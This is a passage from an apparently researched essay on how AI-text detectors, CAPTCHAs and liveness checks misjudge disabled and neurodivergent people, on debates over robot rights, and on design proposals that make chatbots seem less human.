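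Stowe and colleagues' experts showed no significant bias against any group, but they saw only the essays. Teachers also know who handed each essay in, which may affect their judgment. In a 2023 survey of American teenagers, which Chambers and Kelley cite, 10 percent said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. These self-reports don't show whether the accusations began with a teacher or a program. But if detectors have little consistent racial bias and judges who read only the text have none, a gap of that size would suggest that people's expectations of particular students play a part.

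Expectations about style can have a similar effect even when no one has a particular group in mind. Chambers and Kelley describe a university admissions officer whose criteria for spotting AI-written essays closely matched descriptions of how autistic people tell stories. An applicant rejected for that reason would probably never find out. Unspoken suspicion can do harm in other settings too, since research cited in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* found that labeling a text as AI-written changed readers' evaluations more than the text itself did.

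### Two students and their universities

Orion Newby, who has an autism diagnosis, entered Adelphi University in New York in August 2024 through a support program for students with autism and related conditions. That November he submitted a history essay that a tutor from the program had helped him with. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, because the detector Turnitin had given it an AI score of 100 percent. Newsday reported that the university considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby thus seemed like a machine because he wrote well, whereas Williams had seemed like one because of cold writing. Newby said that his disabilities and his tutoring had influenced his style.

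According to the court's decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Newby denied the charge and pointed out that his parents had run the essay through two other detectors, both of which put the chance of AI authorship at zero. The university's integrity officer still found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. The professor was surprised, because he had expected the integrity office to do its own investigation. He wrote to Newby that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again." Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

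Orion Newby's parents hired a lawyer when they learned that a second offense could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. On January 28, 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding against Newby and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. She held that the professor's email had undermined the charge. She also found that Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the results from the other detectors, and not given him a real appeal.

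The decision contains no finding that Newby did not use AI, though CBS News reported one. A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline considers only whether the university acted rationally and followed its own rules. Marber made no ruling on whether Turnitin is reliable. Two detector scores of 0 percent are not much better evidence than one score of 100 percent, especially when the accused student's family chose the detectors. The case shows how hard it is to disprove a score. Newby had a tutor who had worked with him on the essay, but he still needed 14 months, a lawyer and a lawsuit to clear his record.

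The second case is less clear. Nicole Lawtone-Bowles, a student at Purdue Global Law School, has trouble typing for long because of an injury, and the school had approved her use of speech-to-text software. It dismissed her after finding three breaches of academic integrity. She sued in April 2026, a few months before she expected to graduate. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Case spotlights challenges in detecting AI in student work*, she says the school mistook the speed and appearance of dictated text for signs of AI. The dean says she finished near-perfect essays in minutes, which he doubts any student could do by dictation without prohibited help. The school also found faulty citations, which she attributes to not checking her sources properly. The court had not ruled when the article was published.

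Under Purdue Global's own policy, faculty can't rely on detectors alone, and the dean's argument is about speed. Speed is better evidence than style because the school can test it. People talk at around 150 words a minute, so dictating 1,500 words in ten minutes is possible, though doing it without a mistake is much harder. The school could have asked her to dictate an essay on a new question while someone watched. That would still single her out, but she could clear her name by showing what she can do, however her writing looks.

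Frank Emmert, who teaches AI law at Indiana University, told The Indiana Lawyer that instructors who accuse a student should have to meet a higher burden of proof. He also expects some instructors to return to oral exams or to exams in rooms without internet access. Nobody has to guess who wrote a text in these exams, but each format suits different students. An oral exam might be ideal for Lawtone-Bowles and terrible for a student who speaks little, while a handwritten exam could be the reverse. Letting students choose the format would avoid helping one group at the expense of another.

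These methods also have to catch enough cheating to justify the false accusations they cause, and determined cheats can often get around a detector. When Epoch AI told language models to imitate an author's style from five samples, the three commercial detectors missed between 10 and 18 percent of the imitations, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. A student who tries to deceive can therefore check the text and adjust it until it passes, a precaution an honest student has no reason to take.

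### Proving it to a website

Websites use CAPTCHAs to check that visitors are human before they write anything. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photographs that contain a traffic light. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart." Blind people can't solve a visual puzzle. Many sites offer an audio version, but people who are both deaf and blind can't use it, and it can be hard for anyone with a hearing or attention difficulty. The puzzles test sight, hearing or patience, which designers treat as signs of humanity because machines used to lack them.

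This problem gets worse as machines improve. A puzzle works only while people solve it more reliably than software does, so when software gets better, the designer has to make the puzzle harder, and the first people to fail are those who could barely solve the old one. Some newer systems look at behavior instead, such as how the cursor moves. But a person who uses a keyboard or a screen reader may not move a cursor at all, so the tool that gives them access, like Lawtone-Bowles's dictation software, can make them look automated.

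Liveness checks raise the same problem with bodies. Banks and other services use them to check that a camera is pointed at a living person, not a photograph or video. The user may have to blink, smile, turn their head or hold their face inside an oval on the screen. Someone with facial paralysis may be unable to smile on command, a tremor can make it difficult to keep still, and a blind person can't see the oval. People with Parkinson's disease could fail because of the same facial stiffness that can make them seem unfeeling. Failing a check is also more serious than having an email misread, because the person may lose access to a bank account or a benefit payment.

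### A credential instead of a performance

Personhood credentials are meant to replace these repeated tests with a single one. A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to a real person, ideally without revealing which one. A typical design works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office or a company, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential.
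2. The issuer puts the credential on the person's phone or another device.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device sends a cryptographic message showing that it holds a valid credential, but not whose it is.
4. The website stores a code that is different for every site. It can then stop the same person from opening a hundred accounts, but two websites can't compare codes to track someone.

The best-known attempt is World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It scans people's irises to check that nobody registers twice.

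There is a strong case for such credentials where the danger is impersonation or mass fakery. One operator with a language model can run thousands of convincing accounts, and no test of style will reliably distinguish them from accounts run by people. Limiting each person to one credential makes this deception harder, however good the writing gets. Credentials also help people who seem robotic, because a cryptographic proof doesn't depend on tone. If Williams's email had included one, its reader could have thought it cold without doubting that a person wrote it.

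But a credential shows only that a person holds the account. That person could still paste in a chatbot's essay, so a credential would not have helped Newby, since it could not show a teacher whether he wrote his essay. People can also sell or lend their credentials, or have them stolen.

The more serious objection is that a credential only moves the burden of proof to the issuer's office, where a failure has much larger consequences. Someone who fails a CAPTCHA loses access to one website, but someone who can't get a credential could lose access to every site that demands one. An iris scan excludes people without a usable iris, and a document check excludes people without papers. If enrollment failed for only one adult in a thousand, a country with 50 million adults would have 50,000 who could not get a credential. People without papers or with unusual bodies would be greatly overrepresented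 among them.

Several safeguards would reduce this risk. Having more than one issuer, including at least one that uses no biometrics, would give people another option when the first fails. Applicants rejected by a machine should be able to see a person with the power to overrule it, which Adelphi's appeal did not offer. Websites could require proof only where one person with many accounts does real damage, such as in online polls, and leave reading and ordinary conversation open to all. Privacy matters too, because a credential that reveals its holder would force people to give up anonymity to count as human, and some disabled people and abuse victims have good reason to stay anonymous.

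Another approach is to label the machines, by hiding marks in the text they produce or requiring disclosure that they are machines. Chambers and Kelley note that OpenAI has held back a watermark partly because it could stigmatize non-native speakers who use AI to improve their English. That is a fair concern, but people who write without AI would no longer have to prove it, as long as readers didn't find a missing mark suspicious.

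## Whether arguments for machine rights help or harm excluded people

CAPTCHAs and personhood credentials are designed on the assumption that people and machines belong in separate categories. Some philosophers question this division because powerful people have so often used it to exclude other humans. Both these philosophers and their critics say they are on the side of excluded people, but the critics find it insulting to compare those people to machines and think the comparison distracts from the harm machines already do.

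### The argument from exclusion

David Gunkel, in *The Rights of Machines*, starts with care robots that will feed, bathe and keep company with patients at home. Most people regard such a machine as a tool, and think it would have to be almost indistinguishable from a human before anyone owed it anything. Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, objects to that standard. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

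1. People have made being human the condition for moral standing, which means mattering for one's own sake.
2. Those in power have used this condition to exclude other people. Gunkel quotes the legal scholar Christopher Stone, whose list of the excluded includes slaves, women, children and foreigners.
3. A condition with that record is not a reliable test of who matters.
4. So nobody should settle the standing of machines just by pointing out that they aren't human.

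The third step is doubtful because slaveholders did not apply the condition faithfully, since the people they enslaved were human. Black ministers who protested against the display of Ota Benga in a monkey house appealed to his humanity. This history could therefore be a reason to take the condition more seriously. Gunkel could reply, as Wynter argues, that powerful people mistake their own way of life for humanity. That is a good reason to distrust anyone's list of human qualities, but a much weaker reason to distrust species membership as a criterion, because it includes every human.

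Replacing "human" with another condition for moral standing could also exclude some people. Gunkel describes how philosophers have turned from "human" to "person," and quotes Peter Singer's remark that some members of our species might not be persons. A test of reason or speech could admit a clever machine and reject someone with a profound intellectual disability. This risk goes away if being human is enough for moral standing but not required for it. Animals or machines could then qualify on other grounds without humans having to meet the same tests.

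Gunkel doubts that anyone can establish those other grounds. Philosophers don't agree on what consciousness is, and nobody can observe it in someone else. Jeremy Bentham proposed asking whether animals can suffer, but asking this of any being has the same problems. Daniel Dennett concluded that nobody can build a computer that feels pain, because nobody has settled what pain is.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, bases moral consideration on social relations, including how a being appears to the people who live with it. This would protect excluded people poorly. A popular companion robot could have thousands of devoted friends, while a prisoner or an autistic man in an institution may have none. Coeckelbergh's defenders can say that bad relations are open to criticism. But criticizing how a guard treats a prisoner requires saying something about what the treatment is like for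 the prisoner, which is the kind of inner fact the approach was meant to avoid.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza make a case for machine rights that doesn't depend on history. *Gunkel's Criticism of the No-Relevant-Difference Argument for Robot Rights* (2023) sets out its two premises. The first is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. The second is that there could be AIs that don't differ from humans in any relevant way. It follows that some possible AIs would deserve about as much consideration as humans. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* presents this as an extension of human equality, since skin color, ancestry and gender are not relevant differences either. The argument takes nothing away from anyone, but it gives no reason to think that any chatbot on sale is one of these possible AIs.

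### The argument that the comparison demeans people

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, reject the question altogether. They argue as follows:

1. Rights are for beings that live in a body and experience the world through it. Humans are such beings, and Birhane and van Dijk believe animals are too.
2. A robot is something people use to act on the world, like a hammer or a blind person's cane.
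3. So nobody can dehumanize a robot, or wrong it by denying it rights.
4. Putting robots on a list with enslaved people and women therefore does nothing for the robots and demeans the people.
5. Meanwhile, the debate draws attention away from people whom machines are harming now.

Schwitzgebel and Garza would dispute the second premise for some future machines. Birhane and van Dijk doubt that such machines will ever exist, but say the question doesn't matter because the harms are already happening.

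Whether an analogy between AI and slavery demeans anyone depends on what it compares. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against legal personhood for AI, quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who felt that rejecting such personhood was "akin to American slave owners" denying that slaves could have constitutional rights. Solum was comparing two refusals, and a reader can see a similarity between them without thinking that an enslaved person resembled a computer. Still, the slave owners were wrong because the people they enslaved were plainly people, and it is not plain that software is a person.

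Birhane and van Dijk are more persuasive about Coeckelbergh's statement that "we have emancipated slaves, women, and some animals." The word "we" implies that enlightened men gave these groups their freedom and might now give robots theirs. Enslaved people escaped, rebelled and campaigned for their own freedom, and women campaigned for theirs, so no philosopher had to work out for them that they wanted it.

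The claim that arguing for machine rights draws attention away from excluded people is harder to assess. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, was trapped in the road because a delivery robot was blocking the curb ramp. The University of Pittsburgh paused testing of the robots over safety concerns. Birhane and van Dijk say that asking whether the robot has a right to the sidewalk would be like protecting the gun instead of the victim. The example shows whose interests should come first, but it doesn't show that philosophers had caused anyone to neglect her. Nobody seems to have measured whether the effort that goes into machine rights would otherwise go to people like Ackerman.

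### Who would use a robot's rights

*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that robot rights would work less like human rights than like corporate rights, which companies have used against workers, consumers and voters. A company could program its machines to claim a right to be left alone, then rely on that right to escape regulation. Birhane and colleagues also point to the US Supreme Court, which has put the rights of gun owners ahead of public safety. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) also compares robot rights to corporate personhood.

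This objection holds even if machines can suffer. A machine might matter for its own sake, but giving it legal rights could still be dangerous if the company that owns it decides when to use those rights. Some American states have already passed laws denying AI legal personhood.

Gunkel has a partial answer. In Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), he says that robots' rights would differ from human rights. He also argues, in The MIT Press Reader's *2020*, that both sides wrongly assume everything must be either a person or property. The content of the right therefore matters a great deal. A ban on torturing robots for fun would do little to protect a manufacturer, but a right of way for delivery robots would greatly benefit the company that runs them and harm Ackerman.

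### Bryson's essay and the word "slave"

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson puts human welfare first. In her 2010 essay "Robots Should Be Slaves," she argued that people should treat robots as property, not as companions with claims of their own. She knew what the word "slave" implied, but held that dehumanization is wrong only when its target is human.

Birhane and van Dijk, who think nobody can dehumanize a robot, reply that calling something a slave means first treating it as human and then enslaving it. They compare this to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a screaming man. The man was an actor and was unharmed, but one participant was so afraid he had killed him that he checked the death notices in the newspaper. Similarly, a person who plays at owning a slave does not wrong the robot but may be practicing something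 ugly. Audiences could play at this in 1930, when Westinghouse engineers had their robot Rastus sweep the floor.

Bryson later accepted that people can't use the word "slave" without invoking its human history, and explained that she had meant something people own. Her main claim, which doesn't depend on the word, is that people are responsible for the machines they build and should avoid building any to which they would owe moral obligations. That would protect humans from competing claims and, if machines turned out to be capable of suffering, spare them from it.

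### Sophia's citizenship

In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen. Sophia is a talking machine with a woman's face, built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Birhane and van Dijk call its capabilities rudimentary. Saudi Arabia did not specify in the announcement what rights came with the citizenship.

Sophia appeared on stage without a guardian or a headscarf. At the time, a Saudi woman needed a male guardian's permission to marry, get a passport or travel abroad. The government had promised to let women drive, but the ban was still in force. A Saudi woman with a foreign husband could not automatically pass her citizenship to her children. Migrants made up about a third of the population, and most worked under kafala, a sponsorship system that tied their right to stay to one employer. They generally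 needed that employer's consent to change jobs or leave the country, and few had a realistic chance of becoming citizens.

Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia fits what Birhane and colleagues call a "smoke screen." The government and the company got publicity for a robot's rights without having to improve anyone's life. But it worked badly as a distraction, because critics immediately contrasted Sophia's position with that of Saudi women and migrant workers, which drew attention to those people's rights, at least briefly.

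Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia doesn't tell us much about Gunkel's proposal, because the organizers didn't question whether a being has to seem human to count. They honored a machine for looking and talking like a woman, in a country where women had never had equal rights. As far as anyone can tell, including the robot didn't make it easier to include anyone else. Saudi women began driving legally in 2018 and gained the right to travel without a guardian's permission in 2019, but there is no reason to credit Sophia with either change.

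### Describing people as machines

Neuroscientists often describe the brain as a computer, and technologists describe the computer as a brain. Bender objects to this habit, which is much more common than demands for robot rights. Drawing on Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, she argues that the two comparisons together make computers seem wiser than they are and human minds seem simpler. They also encourage people to rank minds by how rational they seem. This ranking puts an emotionless machine at the top, above anyone seen as emotional or irrational, as women and colonized peoples have long been.

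In a February 2026 lecture, Bender quoted a similar complaint that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made in 1985. Dijkstra thought that people who talk about machines as if they were human end up talking about humans as if they were machines. His example was writing on computer-assisted learning, which he thought reduced education to building up conditioned reflexes. The same complaint could be made about the robot that rewards an autistic child for each look at a face.

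It is uncertain how much describing brains as computers changes what people think. Santoro and Monin found no sign that reading about AI makes people value only reason, but their participants did not read about brains as computers.

Bender's most specific example involves disability. In 2021 the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that nobody needs any particular sense to form concepts, so language models might form them too. Bender replies that he could not show that models are like people, so he instead likened Deafblind people to something plainly not human. She found the argument still in use in a *Nature* comment published in February 2026.

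Agüera y Arcas's argument depends on Keller having had a rich mind, so it doesn't imply that she was inferior. It is weak, though, because Keller could touch, smell and taste, and she learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. A model trained only on text has no body or companion of that kind, so her success is little evidence of what it can learn. Deafblind people still have some reason to be annoyed, because the comparison uses them as a borderline case to make a machine's prospects look better. A reader who remembers only that language models are "like Deafblind people" has also learned something false about both.

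### The workers behind the machine

Bender agrees with Birhane's group that talk of autonomous machines hides the people who make them work. Workers label images, rate chatbots' replies and take over when software fails. According to Bender, crowdwork platforms identify these workers to clients only by ID number, which encourages clients to treat them as interchangeable software components. This treatment is close to Haslam's definition of mechanistic dehumanization, and it can happen without the client talking to a chatbot.

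Companies do mention some workers. In a 2026 lecture, Bender cited OpenAI's announcement that more than 260 physicians helped develop ChatGPT Health by commenting on 600,000 of its outputs, or about 2,300 per physician. Physicians lend a health product a prestige that people who label traffic lights don't. The figures show how much human judgment can go into one product, but they don't cover pay or working conditions.

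Sometimes a worker stands in for the machine entirely, like the chess player inside the Turk. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. They alleged that contractors, many of them in the Philippines, made the purchases credited to the app's AI. Facebook's text assistant M, which closed in 2018, openly relied on employees to help write its replies. Robots can have hidden operators too. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid home robot. An employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can steer it through chores it hasn't learned.

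Some of the labor is unpaid. Birhane and van Dijk point out that Google has used its version of the CAPTCHA to produce training data for image recognition. People who had to prove they were human were also helping machines pass the same test.

Birhane and van Dijk conclude that it is hard to say where the machine ends and the workers begin, and so hard to say what would hold the rights. This is a real problem for a robot with a remote operator, but less so for a model that runs without one, since depending on other people's work doesn't disqualify anyone from having rights. Children learn to speak from others, and nobody thinks their words belong to their parents. But the workers' labor does affect what we can conclude from a machine's behavior. The kindness in a chatbot's reply may have come from the people who wrote and rated its training examples.

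### Seeming human and having moral standing

Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument addresses whether a machine could have moral standing, but not whether seeming human is evidence that it does. A person could accept the argument and still not take a chatbot's claim to be afraid as evidence that it has moral standing.

Gunkel mentions Simroid, a robot for training dentists that cries out when a student does something that would hurt a patient. The cry is no evidence of pain, because the robot was built to make it and would do so whether or not it felt anything. A language model's expressions of pain are no evidence either, since the model learned from human descriptions of suffering and then had its replies tuned to please people. Better evidence would have to come from something that designers had not put there to create the impression of pain. Looking for that evidence could itself be cruel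 because, as Gunkel notes, anyone who built a robot that really felt pain to prove that machines can have rights might violate those rights in the process.

Nobody can directly observe another human's pain, but a dentist has more evidence of it than a patient's cry. The patient belongs to the same species and has nerves like the dentist's, so the dentist should expect a drill to hurt even if the patient sits still and says nothing. Someone who relies on outward signs alone can mistakenly feel sorry for Simroid, a robot dental patient, and also overlook the pain of a person whose face doesn't move.

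Gunkel and his critics could agree that resembling a human does not by itself give a robot moral standing. Gunkel distrusts resemblance to humans as a moral standard, and Birhane and van Dijk think a friendly robot is as cold as any other machine. Coeckelbergh would find it harder to agree, because he thinks how a robot appears to people is part of what gives it a moral claim on them.

Bender helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a language model that strings words together without understanding them, and people now ask her how they can know that she isn't one too. She refuses to talk with anyone who won't take her humanity as given. She also acknowledges that, as a white American, she hadn't had to notice this kind of dehumanization before.

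## Design proposals and what tests of them show

Companies can change their machines and how they describe them, but no design can make people take someone else's humanity as given. Researchers have proposed making machines less human-like, representing more kinds of people in them, letting users choose a machine's style, giving affected people power over projects, and changing the words used to describe machines. Most tests of these proposals measure what users think of the machine, but someone who gets called robotic needs to know whether a design changes what users think of other people.

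### Making machines less human-like

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) collects ways to make a chatbot's text seem less human. The researchers began with 20 earlier papers, which suggested edits such as dropping "I" or having the chatbot deny that it has feelings. Eleven of the papers proposed changes to a chatbot's output, but only five of those tested whether the changes made it seem less human. The researchers then had 350 Americans highlight whatever seemed human-like in real chatbot replies and rewrite the replies to seem less human. Each person worked on four replies from a pool of 700. The final inventory has 28 kinds of edit, 13 of which came only from the participants.

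At least one participant found something human-like in about 80 percent of the replies. Participants crossed out "I think," "we," apologies, exclamation marks and advice nobody had asked for. One changed "I'm ready!" to "Prepared for input." Participants also corrected bad grammar and wrong facts, because making mistakes seemed human to them.

Participants deleted expressions of doubt from some replies and added them to others, usually to make the reply more accurate. They cut politeness that sounded like customer service but added it where a reply seemed rude. Some edits failed. One reply claimed that the chatbot had been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012. A participant changed "teenager" to "AI," but the reply still implied that the chatbot had had a childhood.

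Cheng and colleagues warn that this kind of work can mark some language, and the people who produce it, as less human. They therefore reported what participants perceived and made no claims of their own about what is human. That is a sensible precaution for researchers, but it won't help much if companies adopt the edits. Together, many of the edits describe a formal, correct and impersonal style that some people already use. A correspondent mistook an email from Rua Williams for AI output because it lacked warmth. If every chatbot wrote in that style, such mistakes would probably become more common.

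The risk is much smaller for edits that remove false claims, such as a chatbot's claim to own shoes, because they do not diminish people for whom the claims are true. Removing exclamation marks is riskier because people vary in how many they use. A company that mainly wants to avoid deceiving its users could remove the false claims without changing the chatbot's tone.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, sort machines by what they claim to be. A Level 0 machine makes no claim to be like a human. At Level 1 it has human-like features but reminds users that it is a machine. At Level 2 it also implies that it has aims of its own and doesn't correct users who believe this. At Level 3 it claims a self, with feelings or desires. The researchers apply the levels to a robot vacuum cleaner:

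1. A round, silent vacuum is at Level 0. Its owner may give it a name, but nothing in the design asks for one.
2. Suppose the maker programs it to say "I love to vacuum!" Speech makes it human-like, "I" implies an agent, and "love" implies a self with feelings. It jumps to Level 3.
3. The maker adds a line in which the vacuum says it was only kidding, and that a robot can't really love things. It drops to Level 1.

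A robot vacuum that jokes about its own limits may well seem more human than a silent one. DeVrio and colleagues found that even a plain "I'm just an AI" can suggest that the speaker has self-knowledge.

Babel and colleagues think Level 1 should be standard for most products. They would consider Level 2 for an exercise coach or a children's learning tool, and Level 3 only in extreme cases, such as a machine telling a suicidal person that it will miss them. They want users to consent beforehand, in a conversation about realistic scenarios. But few people would think to consent to being deceived in a crisis they don't expect.

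The framework is a workshop draft, and nobody has tested whether using it protects users. A robot's claims to have feelings can influence people. In one experiment the researchers discuss, a small robot tried to sway people's guesses about how many jelly beans were in a jar. It had significantly more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system.

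*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied a chatbot's design characteristics and how sociably it conversed. Users rated the most human-like version 0.39 higher on a "humanlike" scale than the plainest one, and each change alone accounted for about half of that (0.20 and 0.18). But they didn't rate the human-like version as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. In Kim and McGill's theory, machines lower people's opinion of humans by seeming to have feelings. If a plainer chatbot seems just as conscious as a sociable one, making it plainer may not do much to improve how users see other people.

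Companies also have a reason to resist some of these changes. In the American sample of *CompanionSim* (2026), people liked a chatbot less and trusted its competence less when it mentioned being an AI. Lower trust could be an improvement if they had trusted it too much, but a company is unlikely to see it that way. People also liked the chatbot less when it claimed a relationship with the user, so companies could please users by dropping those claims.

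### Representing more kinds of people

Rizvi and colleagues would rather widen the range of behavior that machines present as human. They suggest giving AI agents neurodivergent personas and behaviors so that users get used to different ways of communicating. The idea rests on the contact hypothesis, that dealing with members of a group makes people less prejudiced toward it. A review they cite found that contact usually reduces prejudice. But bad experiences can increase it.

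Their evidence that virtual contact works comes from several kinds of study, none of them quite like the proposal:

| Study | What people encountered | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mulak and Winiewski, 2021 | Diverse characters in video games | More accepting attitudes |
| Breves, 2020 | Computer-controlled characters in virtual reality | Less explicit bias |
| Peck and colleagues, 2013 | A Black virtual body as their own | Less implicit bias |
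| Research on groups in conflict | Members of the other group, with a chatbot's help | Better attitudes between the groups |

Mulak and Winiewski call their evidence preliminary. Rizvi and colleagues describe the 2013 experiment as reducing biased behavior in the real world, but it measured implicit bias, which refers to automatic associations, not to how someone treats people. It also put participants in someone else's skin, which is different from meeting someone. Where chatbots helped groups in conflict, the participants were in contact with actual members of the other group.

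The evidence is better for contact with people. Rizvi and colleagues cite two studies, neither of which used a chatbot. In one, non-autistic people who knew an autistic person had fewer negative perceptions of autism. In the other, autism acceptance training reduced explicit bias and made people more interested in getting to know autistic people.

Players know that a neurodivergent game character stands for a person, but users know that a neurodivergent chatbot is a machine. If the chatbot is blunt and literal and avoids small talk, users may conclude that machines talk this way, as many already believed. Designers then face something like Sparrow's dilemma about the color of robots, since leaving out autistic styles of communication implies that those styles aren't human, and including them may reinforce the idea that they are robotic.

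Announcing that the persona is autistic might prevent this misunderstanding, but it would risk caricature. Autistic people's speech varies too much for one character to represent them all. They may also feel mocked, as some Black participants did when a chatbot imitated African American English.

A more modest version would vary the manner of ordinary assistants without giving them an identity. Some would be brief and others talkative, but none would claim to be autistic. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to use a blunt or a warm assistant for a month, then have them judge job applicants who make little eye contact or speak in a flat voice. A drop in prejudice would support the proposal much more strongly than any evidence from video games.

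### Letting users choose

If people want different things from a machine, it seems natural to let them choose how it behaves. The autistic men in Israel who discussed a robot for social practice wanted to adjust its manner, and many Black Americans in another survey wanted to turn on African American English themselves.

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of fitting a robot to its user. In customization, the user picks the settings, such as the voice or how often the robot sends notifications. In personalization, the software uses the user's behavior to infer what they want.

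Customization is easier to understand and control, but it takes time, and people who lack technical confidence may never do it, so the default matters a great deal. Suppose a chatbot is warm by default and has 1,000 users, 300 of whom would prefer plain replies. If one in five of those 300 finds the setting, 60 get plain replies and 240 don't. If the chatbot instead asked everyone at the start, nearly all of the 300 could have plain replies, and the other 700 would have to answer one extra question.

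A company could also choose a default that suits people who have trouble with the usual one. A review of chatbot accessibility that Rizvi and colleagues cite recommends that chatbots use straightforward, literal language and deal with one thing at a time. Similar guidelines exist for robots, but none of the robot researchers in one study knew about them.

Personalization saves users from having to choose settings, but it relies on guesses about what they need. A robot tutor might interpret looking away as a sign of difficulty. If a child who listens better without eye contact looks at the floor, the robot offers easier exercises. The child completes them, and the software records that easy exercises work well for this child. Andriella and colleagues point out that such a biased system will seem successful by its own measures, because its predictions keep coming true. Early on, when the software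 has little data about the user, it may fall back on stereotypes about age, race or disability. In a brief encounter, the resulting mistakes usually do limited harm. The researchers think the danger is greatest with companion robots that interact with someone for a long time and in many areas of life, because the mistakes can build up and gradually narrow what the robot offers.

They also list dehumanization as a risk of personalized robots. They argue that it happens when a profile takes the place of the person, which can happen even if the whole profile is correct. They acknowledge that the argument is mostly theoretical so far. Still, one can easily imagine an autistic user whose profile correctly says "prefers plain replies" but who would like a joke now and then.

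Letting people change a chatbot's personality won't necessarily make them more careful with it. Participants in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) trusted automation more after using a chatbot with a flexible personality than before, though a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the flexibility caused the change. The researchers warn that human-like traits encourage misplaced trust.

A more basic limitation of choice is that it changes only what the person choosing sees. An autistic woman benefits from being able to set her own assistant to be brief, but this does little for her at work if her manager keeps the cheerful default and still thinks her emails sound robotic.

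### Giving affected people power over the project

Rizvi and colleagues want communities to have decision-making power over technology that affects them, including the power to change its design and outcome, rather than just being asked for their views near the end.

Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka (2024), in *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics*, explain how this could fit into ordinary software development. Many teams use a method called Scrum, which divides work into "sprints" of about two to four weeks. In each sprint, the team picks tasks from a list, completes them, demonstrates the result, discusses what went wrong and plans the next sprint. Hundt and colleagues would include people from minoritized groups on the team, consult others outside it, and add questions for the team to answer as the project moves between stages. Someone could then object after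 a few weeks, before the company has spent years on the product.

In Japanese elder care, one robot was supposed to lead residents in exercises, but the residents joined in only if a staff member stood by and imitated it. The staff had previously designed and led the exercises themselves, and they could have told the developers that residents were responding to the staff and not to the instructions. Raising this objection early might have saved some effort.

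The method is a proposal, and its authors haven't tried it on a project. Its speed could also be a drawback, because research they cite found that frequent changes to an interface can disrupt some vulnerable users.

Rizvi's dissertation includes a small case in which participants did change the product. Annotators were labeling sentences for a collection of anti-autistic language, and they often disagreed. After several rounds of working alone, they met and relabeled sentences together. They tried a fixed scale, then a set of questions that an algorithm turned into a score, and then putting the sentences in order. During the session they simplified the labeling scheme. This gave them influence over how the data would describe prejudice, which is much less power than deciding whether a project should exist. Because they took part as annotators, the case is better evidence about listening to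 workers than about giving power to autistic people in general.

Outsiders have sometimes ended projects, but usually after release. An audit by Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images, a dataset for training image recognition. Microsoft withdrew a tool for recognizing emotions in faces after ethical concerns, including its potential to harm people whose expressions differ from the norm. Hundt and colleagues argue that teams could have caught such flaws earlier and at less cost.

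Consulting people without giving them power is unlikely to achieve this. Rizvi and colleagues interviewed sixteen makers of human-like AI. Six named their organization's priorities as a barrier to accessibility, and one had to "push" to get improvements made. An outside adviser without a veto would probably have even less influence than an employee. Advisers also disagree, as the men in Israel did about whether a robot should give scores. And a company that looks for advisers among its users will miss people such as call center agents, whom customers mistake for its product.

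### Changing the vocabulary

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, want people to stop describing software as if it thinks, decides or talks. They propose that writers say what people use a system for instead of what it can do, for example by calling a model "good for" a task rather than "good at" it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976. He mocked programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and suggested they call it "G0034" and then try to prove that it understood something.

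*Désanthropomorphiser l'IA* (Guillaud, 2026) lists some replacement terms that Inie and Bender propose: "probabilistic automation" for artificial intelligence, "conversation simulator" for chatbot and "undesirable result" for hallucination. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* gives a practical reason for such changes, arguing that presenting a program's output as the system's "judgement" can make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

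Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether wording changes what readers believe. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or neutral language. For example, participants read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the neutral one. Before and after reading, they answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

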